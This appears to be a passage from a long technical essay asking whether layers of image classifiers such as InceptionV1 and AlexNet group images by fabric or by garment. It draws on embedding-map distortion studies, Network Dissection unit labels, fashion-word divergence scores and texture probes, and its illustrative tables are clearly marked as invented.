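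*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the algorithms distort neighbourhoods. For each point, it counts how many of the ten nearest neighbours in the full space are also among the ten nearest on the map. The table gives the average count for t-SNE and UMAP.

| Data | Points | Dimensions | Neighbours kept by t-SNE, of 10 | Neighbours kept by UMAP, of 10 |
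|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 23,822 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Cells from lab-grown brain tissue | 20,272 | 50 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Human genotypes | 3,450 | 53,999 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 485,859 | 768 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

None of these datasets consists of activations from an image classifier. The Wikipedia paragraphs, which a language model had turned into vectors, are the closest to the atlas in number of points and dimensions. UMAP's map of them kept, on average, fewer than one in ten of a paragraph's true neighbours. If the atlas kept no larger a share, most of the patches around a denim patch on the map would not be among those closest to it in mixed4b.

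The map still has some value. A random layout would keep almost none of the neighbours, and the Wikipedia map still had recognisable clusters for subjects such as video games and mathematics. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) similarly cites practical evidence that both algorithms are less reliable for neighbourhoods than their success with clusters might suggest. So it is believable that mixed4b has a broad region of fabrics, but the map tends to lose finer detail, such as whether the nearest thing to a denim jacket is a denim skirt or a leather jacket.

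Distances between clusters are even less informative, and De Bodt and colleagues advise against interpreting them. They also found that maps can exaggerate separation. For example, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one ancestral cluster instead of between two. A patch of denim with lace trim might similarly end up among the denims, making the two fabrics look more distinct than they are. They generally advise using maps to find hypotheses and then testing them on the original data.

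Layers are also hard to compare because UMAP lays out each one separately, so similar features appear in random places on different maps. A reader who finds fabrics in mixed4b and garments in mixed5b cannot tell where the fabric patches from mixed4b are on the mixed5b map.

### Counting neighbours in the full space

A researcher could test this directly, without a map. Suppose she collects 1,600 photographs, 100 for each combination of four garments (jackets, skirts, trousers and waistcoats) and four materials (denim, leather, corduroy and wool). From each photograph, she takes the activation vector at a position on the cloth in mixed4b and at the matching position in mixed5b. She then picks one denim jacket and finds its ten nearest neighbours in each layer, using all 512 dimensions of mixed4b and all 1,024 of mixed5b.

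The counts for the two layers in this table are invented. The row for chance is calculated from the numbers of photographs.

| Layer | Denim jackets | Other denim garments | Jackets in other fabrics | Neither | Total sharing fabric | Total sharing garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4b | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| mixed5b | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Expected by chance | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

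Other denim jackets count towards both totals, so they cannot show which property matters. What matters is the comparison between denim garments that are not jackets and jackets that are not denim. With F for the number of neighbours that share the fabric, G for the number that share the garment and k for the number of neighbours counted, one can write:

D = (F − G) / k

The denim jackets cancel out. In the invented example, D is (8 − 4)/10 = +0.4 in mixed4b and (5 − 8)/10 = −0.3 in mixed5b. If the neighbourhood claim is true, D should change from positive to negative in this way on average over all 1,600 patches. If D fell only from +0.4 to +0.1, fabric would matter less in the late layers but still outweigh garment, so the second half of the claim would be false. If D were already negative in mixed4b, the first half would be false, however convincing the fabrics on the map looked.

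The researcher also has to decide what "nearest" means. Straight-line distance depends on the vectors' lengths, so a strongly lit patch of denim might be far from a dim one only because it activates the same units more. Since the atlas generates its pictures with an objective that emphasises direction, it would make sense to report cosine similarity, which ignores length, as well as straight-line distance.

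Colour is probably the biggest threat to the test, because most denim is blue. In *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations*, Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues (2016) provide some evidence of this from CaffeNet. For every unit, they compared activations on fashion photographs with and without a given word in their text or tags, then listed the words that stood out most in each layer. On photographs from a Japanese fashion site, "denim" and "denim shirt" were among the top words in the first of seven layers, alongside "blue". That layer seems too early to represent a jacket or a weave, so colour is the likely explanation.

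The rest of their lists fit the expected order fairly well. "Stripes" stood out in the third layer, "cardigan" in the fourth and "long skirt" in the last. On photographs from the online marketplace Etsy, "lace" stood out in the third layer, but "floral" stood out in the last, even though it describes a pattern. These results concern the units that respond most to each word, not which photographs are neighbours, so they don't confirm or refute the neighbourhood claim. They do show that the denim test needs black denim and plain blue cotton. If a blue cotton skirt is as close to the denim jacket as a denim skirt is, the layer is grouping by colour.

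### Published neighbour counts

No published study appears to have run this test with labels for both fabric and garment. The closest is by Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, who counted neighbours in ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. They used 300 ImageNet classes with 300 images each, and found each image's 30 nearest neighbours at a series of layers. Their measure is the average share of neighbours that belong to the image's own class:

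χ = (1/N) × Σ (same-class neighbours of image i)/k, summed over all N images

with N = 90,000 and k = 30. Random neighbours would give about 0.003. The measured share stayed close to zero for most of the network and was still only 0.10 at layer 142. Over the next ten layers it rose to 0.72. Other ResNets, and networks from another family called VGG, also had a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise near the end.

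By layer 97 the images had split into two large clusters, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. After layer 142 these clusters broke up, first into groups of related classes, such as four-wheeled vehicles, and then into single classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes the same sequence in ResNet152.

This supports the half of the neighbourhood claim about late layers, since garment classes are ImageNet classes like any other. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) adds further support. It compared images with an activation profile for each class, using the layer just before the classifier in ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, and found that images were closest to the profile of their own class. Neither result is surprising, because both come from layers so close to the final scores.

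The study by Doimo and colleagues does not show how the early half of the network groups images. A low share of same-class neighbours in the middle of the network is consistent with grouping by fabric, but also with grouping by colour, background or anything else. The study also compared whole images position by position, so two photographs of the same denim could be far apart merely because the jacket is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The atlas mostly avoids this problem by comparing single positions.

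In their results for layer 34, a few images appeared in the neighbourhoods of a huge number of others, the most frequent in 75,663 of the 90,000. These "hubs" were mostly simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background. In the denim test, a plain, evenly lit piece of cloth could plausibly become a hub too. It would then be a neighbour of leather, lace and denim, and could make fabrics seem to cluster when the layer was only grouping plain patches. Counting how often each patch appears in other patches' neighbourhoods would reveal any hubs.

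### Fashion-MNIST

Several studies have traced clothing images through a network's layers using Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images in ten classes: T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. The images have no fabric labels. At that size, stripes or a bold print might still be visible, but a weave or a fine knit would not. Activation maps of these images can therefore show at which layers garment categories separate, but almost nothing about fabrics.

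*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) presented t-SNE maps for layers 17 to 173 of a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Fashion-MNIST. The three kinds of footwear began as one connected group. Sandals had separated by layer 69, and sneakers and ankle boots had separated from each other by layer 101. Bags started as two groups, which touched by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by layer 163 or 173. This suggests that late layers can bring together objects that look different as well as separate ones that look alike. These are again impressions from two-dimensional maps, though, and t-SNE produced a new map for each layer.

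A personal project, *How Neural Networks Learn to See*, used UMAP and found a similar order in a network with only two convolutional and two fully connected layers. All ten classes were mixed in the first layer. Footwear began to separate from upper-body clothes in the second. Trousers and bags began to separate in the third, while pullovers still overlapped with coats. By the last layer before the class scores, the classes formed ten fairly tight clusters. The project's images show little of the knit that would help distinguish a pullover from a woven coat in a detailed photograph, which may be one reason the two classes overlapped for so long.

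*UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the algorithm, applied it directly to Fashion-MNIST and found the same structures as t-SNE. Some of the grouping on layer maps is therefore already in the pictures before a classifier processes them, which makes the progression harder to interpret.

*How deep is deep enough?* (2018) used a score for how well each layer separates the classes, instead of maps, and applied it to fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST. It also tested a network trained on handwritten digits without labels, and the digits still became steadily better separated over about 30 layers. Better separation with depth therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned the categories from labels.

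## Scoring units against labels for textures, materials and clothing

If people have marked where a photograph shows lace, wood or a car, a program can compare the marked pixels with those that activate each unit. Researchers can then count the texture units and object units in each layer, which they cannot do with maps. A team at MIT did this with photographs of scenes, objects and surfaces. Vittayakorn and colleagues used a similar idea in their study of fashion words. Most of the detailed results come from AlexNet or CaffeNet, where any progression from textures to objects has to occur within five convolutional layers.

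### How Network Dissection labels a unit

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined five collections of labelled photographs into one, called Broden. It has 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because a word like "skyscraper" can name both an object and a scene. The textures come from Cimpoi and colleagues, and the materials come from OpenSurfaces, which has a general fabric category. Most labels apply to an outlined area, but a texture label applies to the whole photograph.

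The method runs every Broden photograph through the network and records a unit's activation at every position. It then finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. Because the grid of activations is coarser than the photograph, the program enlarges it to the photograph's size, filling in values between the original ones, and marks every pixel that reaches the threshold. The score for a unit k and a concept c is the intersection over union, or IoU:

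IoU(k, c) = Σ (pixels that both the unit and the label mark) / Σ (pixels that either marks)

The sums include only photographs with at least one label of the same type as c. For "knitted", these are the texture photographs. Suppose there are four of them, each with 100 pixels, and that one unit marks the following invented numbers of pixels:

| Photograph | Label | Pixels that the unit marks |
|---|---|---|
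| A | knitted | 12 |
| B | knitted | 6 |
| C | woven | 4 |
| D | dotted | 0 |

The unit marks 18 knitted pixels. Together, the unit and the "knitted" label cover 204 pixels (200 knitted and 4 woven), so the score for "knitted" is 18/204, or about 0.09. The score for "woven" is 4/118, or about 0.03. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept if its score exceeds 0.04, and keep only the highest-scoring label if several qualify. They would count this unit as a knitting detector, although it missed 182 of the 200 knitted pixels.

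A cut-off of 0.04 is low, but a unit must still be somewhat selective to reach it. If the 47 textures were equally common, a unit that marked every pixel of every texture photograph would score only 1/47, or about 0.02, for each texture. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks compare.

A texture score counts only texture photographs, so a unit with a high score for "knitted" could also respond to rows of office windows without lowering that score. Conversely, a good detector for a common material may score too low to earn the label if it marks only a small share of that material's pixels. Suppose cloth fills 15% of the pixels in the material photographs, and a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels there. Even if every marked pixel shows cloth, the score is only 0.5/15, or about 0.03, so the unit could miss the label "fabric" despite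 responding only to cloth.

### Texture units do not simply give way to object units

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer account of the work and counts each type of unit in AlexNet's five convolutional layers. It does not name the training set beside these counts, but the totals match those that Bau and colleagues report for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. The network had therefore learned to recognise places, such as kitchens and coasts, rather than garments.

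The counts come from human descriptions, not IoU scores. People looked at the image patches that most activated a unit and wrote a short phrase describing what the patches had in common. A unit counted as interpretable if raters then judged the phrase valid. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts.

| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Texture | Material | Object | Texture units, share of layer | Object units, share of layer |
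|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 53 | 2 | 22 | 21% | 9% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 64 | 2 | 109 | 17% | 28% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 72 | 9 | 127 | 19% | 33% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 23 | 8 | 114 | 9% | 45% |

The number of texture units rises to a peak of 72 in conv4, while object units are already more common from conv3 on. The peak is partly due to layer size, since conv3 and conv4 have the most units. Texture units make up about a fifth of each of the first four layers and about a tenth of conv5. The layers therefore do not divide neatly into texture layers followed by object layers.

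Between conv2 and conv4, object units gain about 24 percentage points while texture units lose only 2. The offsetting decline is mostly in colour units, which fall from 18% of the layer to 5%, and in units that raters could not interpret, which fall from 51% to 33%. If the same were true of InceptionV1, the object units in its middle layers would add to the texture units rather than replace them, which is also what the picture catalogue of that network appears to show. In AlexNet, objects seem to replace textures only between conv4 and conv5.

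Material units are rare, with at most nine in any layer and most of them in conv4 and conv5. This is what one would expect if recognising wool or leather takes more than a local pattern, but 21 units across the whole network are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The automatic labels agree less well with people's judgement for textures than for most other types. Raters accepted the IoU label for 26% of the texture units in conv1, 58% in conv2, 42% in conv3, 54% in conv4 and 39% in conv5. For human descriptions of the texture units, the figures ranged from 68% to 96%. Raters took one unit in conv4 for a window detector, but its best automatic label was "chequered". Another had the automatic label "crosswalk", while people described it as detecting horizontal lines. A façade full of windows forms a chequered pattern, so both descriptions of the first unit may fit the photographs, but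 "window" would make it an object unit and "chequered" a texture unit.

Bau and colleagues also tested versions of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet and on scenes. In the scene-trained version, as in the other designs, Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene units in higher layers. Some units there responded to more than one thing. In layer 4e, for example, one responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets.

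Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that object units in AlexNet's conv5 detect textures or materials earlier in training. Individual units did change what they detected. Two detected roads before switching to cars and aeroplanes, which suggests that they first learned the object's usual background.

Retraining an ImageNet network on scenes also changed the labels of 117 of the 256 units in conv5. The researchers judged that the old and new concepts had a similar shape for 47 of these units, a similar texture for 31, similar colours for 18 and a similar type of object for 13, with no clear pattern for the other 8. Shape was the most common link, so many conv5 units seem to depend on more than surface pattern.

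The training task also affects the balance between texture and object detectors. Networks trained without human labels, for instance to colour in grey photographs or to follow moving patches in video, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. Texture units therefore do not require labels like "velvet" or "wool", and a fabric cluster could in principle form without them. Object units seem to depend more on labels. Training without dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, also produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

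### Searching the unit lists for cloth

CSAIL, the MIT laboratory where the team worked, published the best label for every unit in many of these layers, titling each list with its totals. The list for conv3 of a scene-trained AlexNet is *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, and the list for conv5 after much longer training is *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The list for conv3 of a network trained on ImageNet and scenes together is *110/384 units covering 40 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, and the list for conv1 of a network trained on ImageNet alone is *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*.

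The texture label counts below come from going through the lists. The last column gives the best score for each texture word that could describe cloth.

| Training set and layer | Units over the cut-off | Of these, texture labels | Textures that cloth can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, conv1 | 13 of 96 | 6 | frilly 0.05, lacelike 0.03 |
| Scenes, conv3 | 101 of 384 | 57 | lacelike 0.10, paisley 0.04, woven 0.02 |
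| ImageNet and scenes, conv3 | 110 of 384 | 68 | lacelike 0.09, waffled 0.06, woven 0.05 |
| Scenes, conv5 | 99 of 256 | 36 | paisley 0.12, woven 0.07, lacelike 0.02 |

None of the four lists has a unit whose best label is "fabric", "knitted" or the name of a garment. The texture labels are mostly geometric, such as grid, perforated, zigzagged and chequered. Cloth often has these patterns, but so do fences, tiles and façades. Even "lacelike" describes a look rather than a type of fabric, so a unit with that label might respond to wrought iron as readily as to a lace collar.

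The labels closest to clothing are in conv5 of the scene-trained network, which has one unit each for "closet" (0.05), "shoe shop" (0.04) and "curtain" (0.05). The closet unit might respond to hanging garments, but it could equally respond to rails, shelves or doors. The label "top" also appears in conv3, but it probably refers to the top of a table or cabinet, because it is a part label in a collection full of furniture.

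Early in training, "knitted" does appear as the best label for unit 52 of conv5 in MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, but with a score of only 0.03. Much later in training, the unit's best label is "field", also at 0.03. Both scores are below the cut-off, where a label means little, so the change is hardly evidence that a knitting detector became a field detector.

Labels above the cut-off can also be wrong. In conv1 of the ImageNet network, five units qualify as "veined" and one as "frilly", but first layers mainly detect edges. An edge detector can qualify for these labels because veined and frilly surfaces have many edges of the right kind.

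In conv3 of the scene-trained network, 20 of the 31 units with object labels are labelled grass, trees or sky. Broden classes these as objects, but in a small patch of a photograph grass is a surface pattern, much like fur or tweed. Some of the units with object labels in AlexNet's middle layers may therefore be responding to textures. If so, the counts understate how much of a middle layer responds to surfaces.

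Texture units make up 15% of conv3 and 14% of conv5 in the scene-trained network, according to these automatic labels. The human descriptions showed a much sharper fall. The two lists come from different points in training, and raters rejected most of the automatic texture labels in conv5, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The absence of cloth from these lists is only weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers in general. Each list gives only the best label for each unit, so a unit labelled "woven" might score nearly as well for "knitted". The later lists also come from a network trained to recognise scenes, a task with little need to distinguish cardigans from sweatshirts. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if Broden lacks the concept it detects. A proper search would need to test the last layers of an ImageNet network on photographs with garments outlined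 and fabrics labelled.

### What happens when the units are mixed

Labelling units makes sense only if units are meaningful pieces of the network. Bau and colleagues tested this in a scene-trained AlexNet by applying a random rotation Q to the 256 units of conv5, replacing each activation vector h with Qh. Each of the 256 new units was a random mixture of the original ones, but the activation vectors kept their lengths and the angles between them.

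The mixtures had detectors for 80% fewer different concepts than the original units. If concepts lay in most directions, the mixtures should have matched as many as the units did. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on ImageNet and on a larger set of scenes, and interpretability dropped in both.

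Rotating the activations loses no information, since the next layer can undo the rotation. To check that a network could also learn from rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues kept the lower layers fixed and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy on scenes rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

Texture labels seem to survive rotation better than object labels. MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the detectors that remain in a conv4 layer after a full rotation. Of these 49 detectors, 41 have texture labels, seven have object labels and one has a part label. The texture labels include 22 for "grid" and one for "woven", with an IoU of 0.05. A random mixture of units can therefore still qualify as a texture detector, perhaps because a repeating pattern fills a whole photograph and activates many units at once.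 This makes a texture label weaker evidence of a dedicated unit than an object label is. Measuring the difference would require comparing this list with one for the same layer before rotation.

The rotation test also affects what we can infer from unit counts about the neighbourhood claim. Suppose a layer has one unit for lace and one for denim, so a lace patch has the vector (1, 0) and a denim patch (0, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The first of the new units responds equally to both fabrics, so it is useless as a detector of either. But the distance between the two patches is still 1.41. Rotation preserves the distance between every pair of patches in a layer, so each patch keeps the same neighbours.

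A layer could therefore have a tight group of fabrics without any fabric units, so the missing labels in AlexNet do not contradict the fabrics on the map of mixed4b. Likewise, a layer with many texture units need not place fabrics near one another. Unit labels matter more for the composition claim, because texture features must be identified before anyone can test what later layers do with them.

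### Words from fashion websites

Broden has no vocabulary for fashion, but Vittayakorn and colleagues drew up word lists for CaffeNet's layers using the vocabulary of people who sell or photograph clothes online.

Their first source was Etsy, where they collected over 2.8 million product pages and kept only the clothing, which had 247 subcategories. They then grouped each shop's products by the wording of the listing and kept one per group, because sellers often list almost the same item many times. This left 173,175 products. They took the 250 most frequent adjectives in the titles and descriptions as candidate words.

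The second source was Wear, a Japanese site where people post photographs of their outfits. A random sample gave 212,129 images, many of them badly lit phone pictures. The researchers machine-translated the users' tags into English, merged synonyms, corrected the errors they noticed and kept the 250 most frequent tags.

For each word and unit, they took the unit's strongest activation anywhere in each photograph and drew up two histograms, P⁺ for photographs with the word and P⁻ for the others. They measured the difference between the two with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

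S = Σ P⁺(x) log(P⁺(x)/P⁻(x)) + Σ P⁻(x) log(P⁻(x)/P⁺(x)), summed over the bins x of the histogram

S is zero if the histograms are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the word is "lace" and the histograms have only two bins, weak and strong. A unit responds strongly to 60% of the photographs labelled "lace" and to 20% of the others. With natural logarithms, the first sum is 0.6 log 3 + 0.4 log 0.5, or 0.382, and the second is 0.2 log(1/3) + 0.8 log 2, or 0.335, so S is about 0.717.

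To compare layers, the researchers took the largest S in each layer and divided it by the total for all seven:

share of layer l = (largest S in layer l) / (sum of the largest S in every layer)

If the largest values for "lace" were 0.10, 0.20, 0.72, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.13, they would add up to 2.00, and the third layer's share would be 0.72 / 2.00 = 0.36. For each layer, the researchers then ranked all 250 words by this share and listed the top ten. The table gives a selection, with some tags slightly reworded.

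| Layer | Etsy | Wear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | orange, colorful, bright, blue, exact, specific | blue, green, denim, denim shirt, leopard |
| 2 | green, red, purple, ruffle | denim jacket, pink, red socks, white shirt |
| 3 | bright, pink, lace, black | striped tops, stripes, denim shirt, backpack |
| 4 | flattering, vintage, romantic, waist | bucket hat, sleeveless, long cardigan, stole |
| 5 | elegant, natural, delicate, chic | shorts, denim, dotted, gingham check, sandals |
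| 6 | soft, genuine, stretchy, friendly | white skirt, flared skirt, overalls, beret |
| 7 | sleeve, acrylic, newborn, floral, waist | long skirt, midi skirt, gaucho pants, white |

Colours dominate the first two layers on both sites. On Wear, garments become common in the fourth layer and make up most of the list in the last two. The words used as labels come from people with no interest in neural networks.

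The fifth layer fits less well. Its Wear list includes denim, dots, gingham and stripes alongside shorts, sandals and a type of coat, so both patterns and garments stand out in that layer. This agrees with the unit counts in AlexNet, where texture units remain while the number of object units grows.

"Denim jacket" is the top Wear tag in the second layer, two layers before most garments appear. The likely reason is colour, as with "denim" in the first layer, because seven of the other nine tags name a colour, including "red socks" and "white shirt". "Denim" appears again in the fifth layer, where it could reflect a response to the cloth or to the shorts and trousers made from it.

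"Floral" and "acrylic" are equally unexpected in the last layer. A layer suited to recognising objects might respond to the flowers in a floral print, but acrylic, a fibre, is almost impossible to see in a photograph this small. "Newborn" appears in the same list, so the units may respond to a kind of product that sellers often describe as acrylic, such as knitted baby hats.

Vittayakorn and colleagues recognise this vocabulary problem and explain that "genuine" on Etsy usually belongs to "genuine leather", and "many" to sweatshirts that come in many designs. The words can therefore stand for something else in the photographs. "White" may be another case. It is a colour, yet four of the ten Wear tags in the last layer include it. The list also includes long skirts and a straw hat, which suggests summer outfits.

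The share can also rank words highly when they have almost no visual meaning. Suppose the largest S for "exact" were 0.004 in the first layer and 0.001 in each of the other six. Its share in the first layer would be 0.40, higher than the 0.36 for lace in the third layer of the earlier example, even though no unit responds to "exact" to any useful degree. This may be why "exact", "specific" and "welcome" are among the first layer's top words on Etsy.

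To test whether the divergence reflects anything people can see, the researchers had crowdsourcing workers judge the 100 most frequent Etsy words. For each word, five workers compared 50 pairs of photographs, one with the word in its listing and one without, and chose the photograph that fit the word better. Words like "pink" and "floral" came out as highly visual, while "due" and "possible" did not.

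The researchers then trained a classifier for each word on the 100 units with the highest divergence. Across words, the classifiers' accuracy correlated at 0.76 with the human judgements, slightly better than the 0.74 for classifiers that used all 9,568 units. Training a second classifier for each word on the photographs the first was most confident about raised the correlation to 0.80. A measure based only on how often words occur together in books reached 0.14. These results show that the high-divergence units carry information about visible properties.

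A word's share in the middle layers correlated positively with how visual people found it, but in the last fully connected layers the correlation was negative. Vittayakorn and colleagues suggest that the last layers respond to abstract words only indirectly linked to what is visible, such as "genuine". That is plausible, but the result partly follows from the measure. A word's seven layer shares always add up to 1, so if visual words have larger shares in the middle layers, they must have smaller shares elsewhere. The negative correlation therefore does not show that the last layers represent visible properties poorly.

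### Training on garment categories

In the original CaffeNet, the divergence was spread almost equally over the layers. Retraining the network on Etsy to predict the 250 adjectives directly increased it mostly in the last layer, as one might expect, since that layer is closest to the output. Retraining it instead to predict the product's subcategory, such as T-shirt or dress, increased it most in conv4.

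If garment categories depended only on new combinations in the last layers, training on them should have changed those layers most. The rise in conv4 suggests that better garment recognition also needs better features halfway through the network. Those features could be textures, but they could also be necklines, sleeves or patterns, and the conv4 words on Wear include "sleeveless" and "stole". The top words in each layer stayed much the same after retraining, so retraining seems to have refined the network's existing organisation more than it created a new one.

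The researchers also checked where in a photograph the high-divergence units respond. They covered one small square at a time, recorded how each unit's activation changed, and added up the results for the units with the highest divergence. Maps that combined more units located the clothing better, and the researchers conclude that such properties usually involve several units. But for "shorts", the method wrongly highlighted the legs. Bare legs nearly always accompany shorts, so units that respond to legs can predict the word without representing the garment. Similarly, a cardigan unit might respond to the shirt collar worn underneath.

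### Later ways to label units

*Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found that units with object labels from network dissection miss many images of the object and respond to many images without it. This is unsurprising, because the cut-off is low enough for a unit to qualify while covering only a small part of a concept. The object counts in AlexNet therefore don't show how many units recognise objects reliably. The same caution applies to textures, for which raters accepted the automatic labels even less often in most layers.

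Newer tools make it easier to choose the words. CLIP-Dissect matches units with words using CLIP, a model trained on photographs and their captions, so nobody has to outline anything in the images. According to the code page *CLIP dissect*, users can supply their own concepts in a text file, one per line. A researcher could enter denim, corduroy, lace, cardigan and kimono and look for the best match for each unit of InceptionV1. These labels alone would not separate fabric from garment, because captions mention cardigans and knitting together.

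Researchers can also label the features that sparse autoencoders extract from InceptionV1. In 2025, Bozoukov trained autoencoders on about a billion activation vectors each, with 16 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. Many features in the branches with 5 by 5 windows relate to animals. In mixed4b, the layer where the fabric observation was made, these features respond mainly to particular poses and orientations, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they seem specific to species.

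These results describe one branch of each layer, so fabric features could be in the others. The autoencoder's training data may also have underrepresented cloth, because Bozoukov kept only the ten longest activation vectors from each photograph to save computation, and a plain sleeve or a smooth curtain probably activates the layer less strongly than a face does. Sampling positions at random, as Carter and colleagues did for the atlas, would make the autoencoder more likely to learn fabric features.

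## How much each layer reveals about texture, fabric and object

The units in a layer can together distinguish denim from corduroy even if no single unit is specific to either, so researchers also test whole layers. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on a layer's activations and check whether it can identify the texture, fabric or object in new photographs.

### What a linear probe measures

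A linear probe has a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, for each possible answer c. For an activation vector h it computes

score for c = b + w · h

and chooses the answer with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's weights and constants, so the network stays as it was. InceptionV1 uses the same formula to turn its averaged mixed5b activations into class scores. A linear probe therefore tests whether a layer holds information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, which is a stricter requirement than holding it at all. The pixels of a photograph contain everything the network could find out about a jacket, but a weighted sum of pixels would be a poor judge of denim.

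A probe's accuracy should be compared with that of the same probe on an untrained network, whose weights are random. Random filters still pass on colour and contrast, which may be enough to tell denim from white lace. If a probe on mixed4b classifies fabric correctly in 70% of new photographs and scores 50% on the untrained network, only the 20-point difference can be due to what the network learned.

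If the collection has several photographs of each garment, the probe might learn to recognise each garment and memorise its fabric label. To check, a researcher can give each garment a random fabric label, the same in all its photographs, and retrain the probe. The random labels are unrelated to the actual fabric, so a probe that still predicts them in new photographs of the same garments must be recognising individual garments.

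The probe should also get the same number of inputs from each layer. Mixed5b has twice as many units as mixed4b, and a probe with more inputs has more ways to fit its labels. One remedy is to compress each layer's activations to the same size before training the probe.

### Pooling that discards position

A layer produces one activation vector per position, but a probe takes one vector per photograph. Joining the vectors end to end would give the probe separate inputs for a knitted texture at top left and the same texture at bottom right. Orderless pooling, which makes more sense for textures, combines the vectors and discards their positions. The simplest version averages each unit's activation across all positions.

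Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a richer summary, the Gram matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of units responds at the same positions. To calculate it, they multiplied the two units' activations at every position and added up the products. This is the table of G values that Olah and colleagues later used to keep their generated images from looking alike.

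To see what the Gram matrix keeps and loses, imagine a layer with one unit for ribbing and one for blue, and pictures with only four positions:

| Picture | Ribbing unit | Blue unit | G(ribbing, ribbing) | G(ribbing, blue) | G(blue, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces of blue ribbed knit on white | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| The same two pieces, moved | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
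| White ribbing beside plain blue cloth | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Each unit has the same average in all three pictures, so the averages don't distinguish the pictures. The Gram matrix is different for the third picture because its ribbing and its blue never appear in the same place. It is the same for the first two, which differ only in layout.

A common alternative is the Fisher vector, which also ignores position. It sorts a layer's activation vectors into clusters, allowing a vector to belong partly to several, and records how the vectors in each cluster differ from that cluster's average.

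### Textures, materials and scenes, layer by layer

Lin and Maji (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Texture Representations*, trained linear classifiers on Gram matrices from four layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet-trained network with 13 convolutional layers. They used four collections of photographs. Cimpoi and colleagues' collection covers 47 texture words. The Flickr Material Database has web photographs of ten materials, including fabric and leather, and KTH-T2b has 11 materials photographed under controlled conditions. MIT Indoor covers 67 kinds of indoor scene, such as bookstores and laundromats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The row for guessing is calculated from the number of classes.

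| Layer | Convolutions so far | Units | Texture words | Flickr materials | KTH-T2b materials | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu2_2 | 4 | 128 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 59.9 | 32.2 |
| relu3_3 | 7 | 256 | 59.0 | 62.2 | 71.3 | 54.5 |
| relu4_3 | 10 | 512 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 78.8 | 71.1 |
| relu5_3 | 13 | 512 | 69.9 | 80.2 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| Guessing | – | – | 2.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 1.5 |

Textures become readable slightly earlier in the network than scenes. After four convolutions, accuracy on texture words is already 61% of its final value, compared with 44% for scenes. By the tenth convolution, both have reached about 98% of their final values.

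Texture also remains readable through the last layer. Looking only at labelled units can hide this, because the share of texture units in AlexNet fell by about half in the last convolutional layer. A layer can apparently have fewer texture units and still distinguish textures at least as well through combinations of units.

Part of the rise over the first three rows may come from the size of the Gram matrices, which grow from 8,256 distinct values to 131,328. The last two layers are easier to compare because their matrices are the same size. Between them, accuracy rises by 1.1 points for texture words, 0.2 for the KTH-T2b materials and 1.7 for scenes, but by 6.8 for the Flickr materials. The Flickr photographs may also show the object made of the material, which a later layer could recognise, whereas the KTH-T2b photographs show only bare surfaces. If so, the late gain on the Flickr materials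 would come from recognising objects. However, the figures come from a single split of each collection into training and test photographs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

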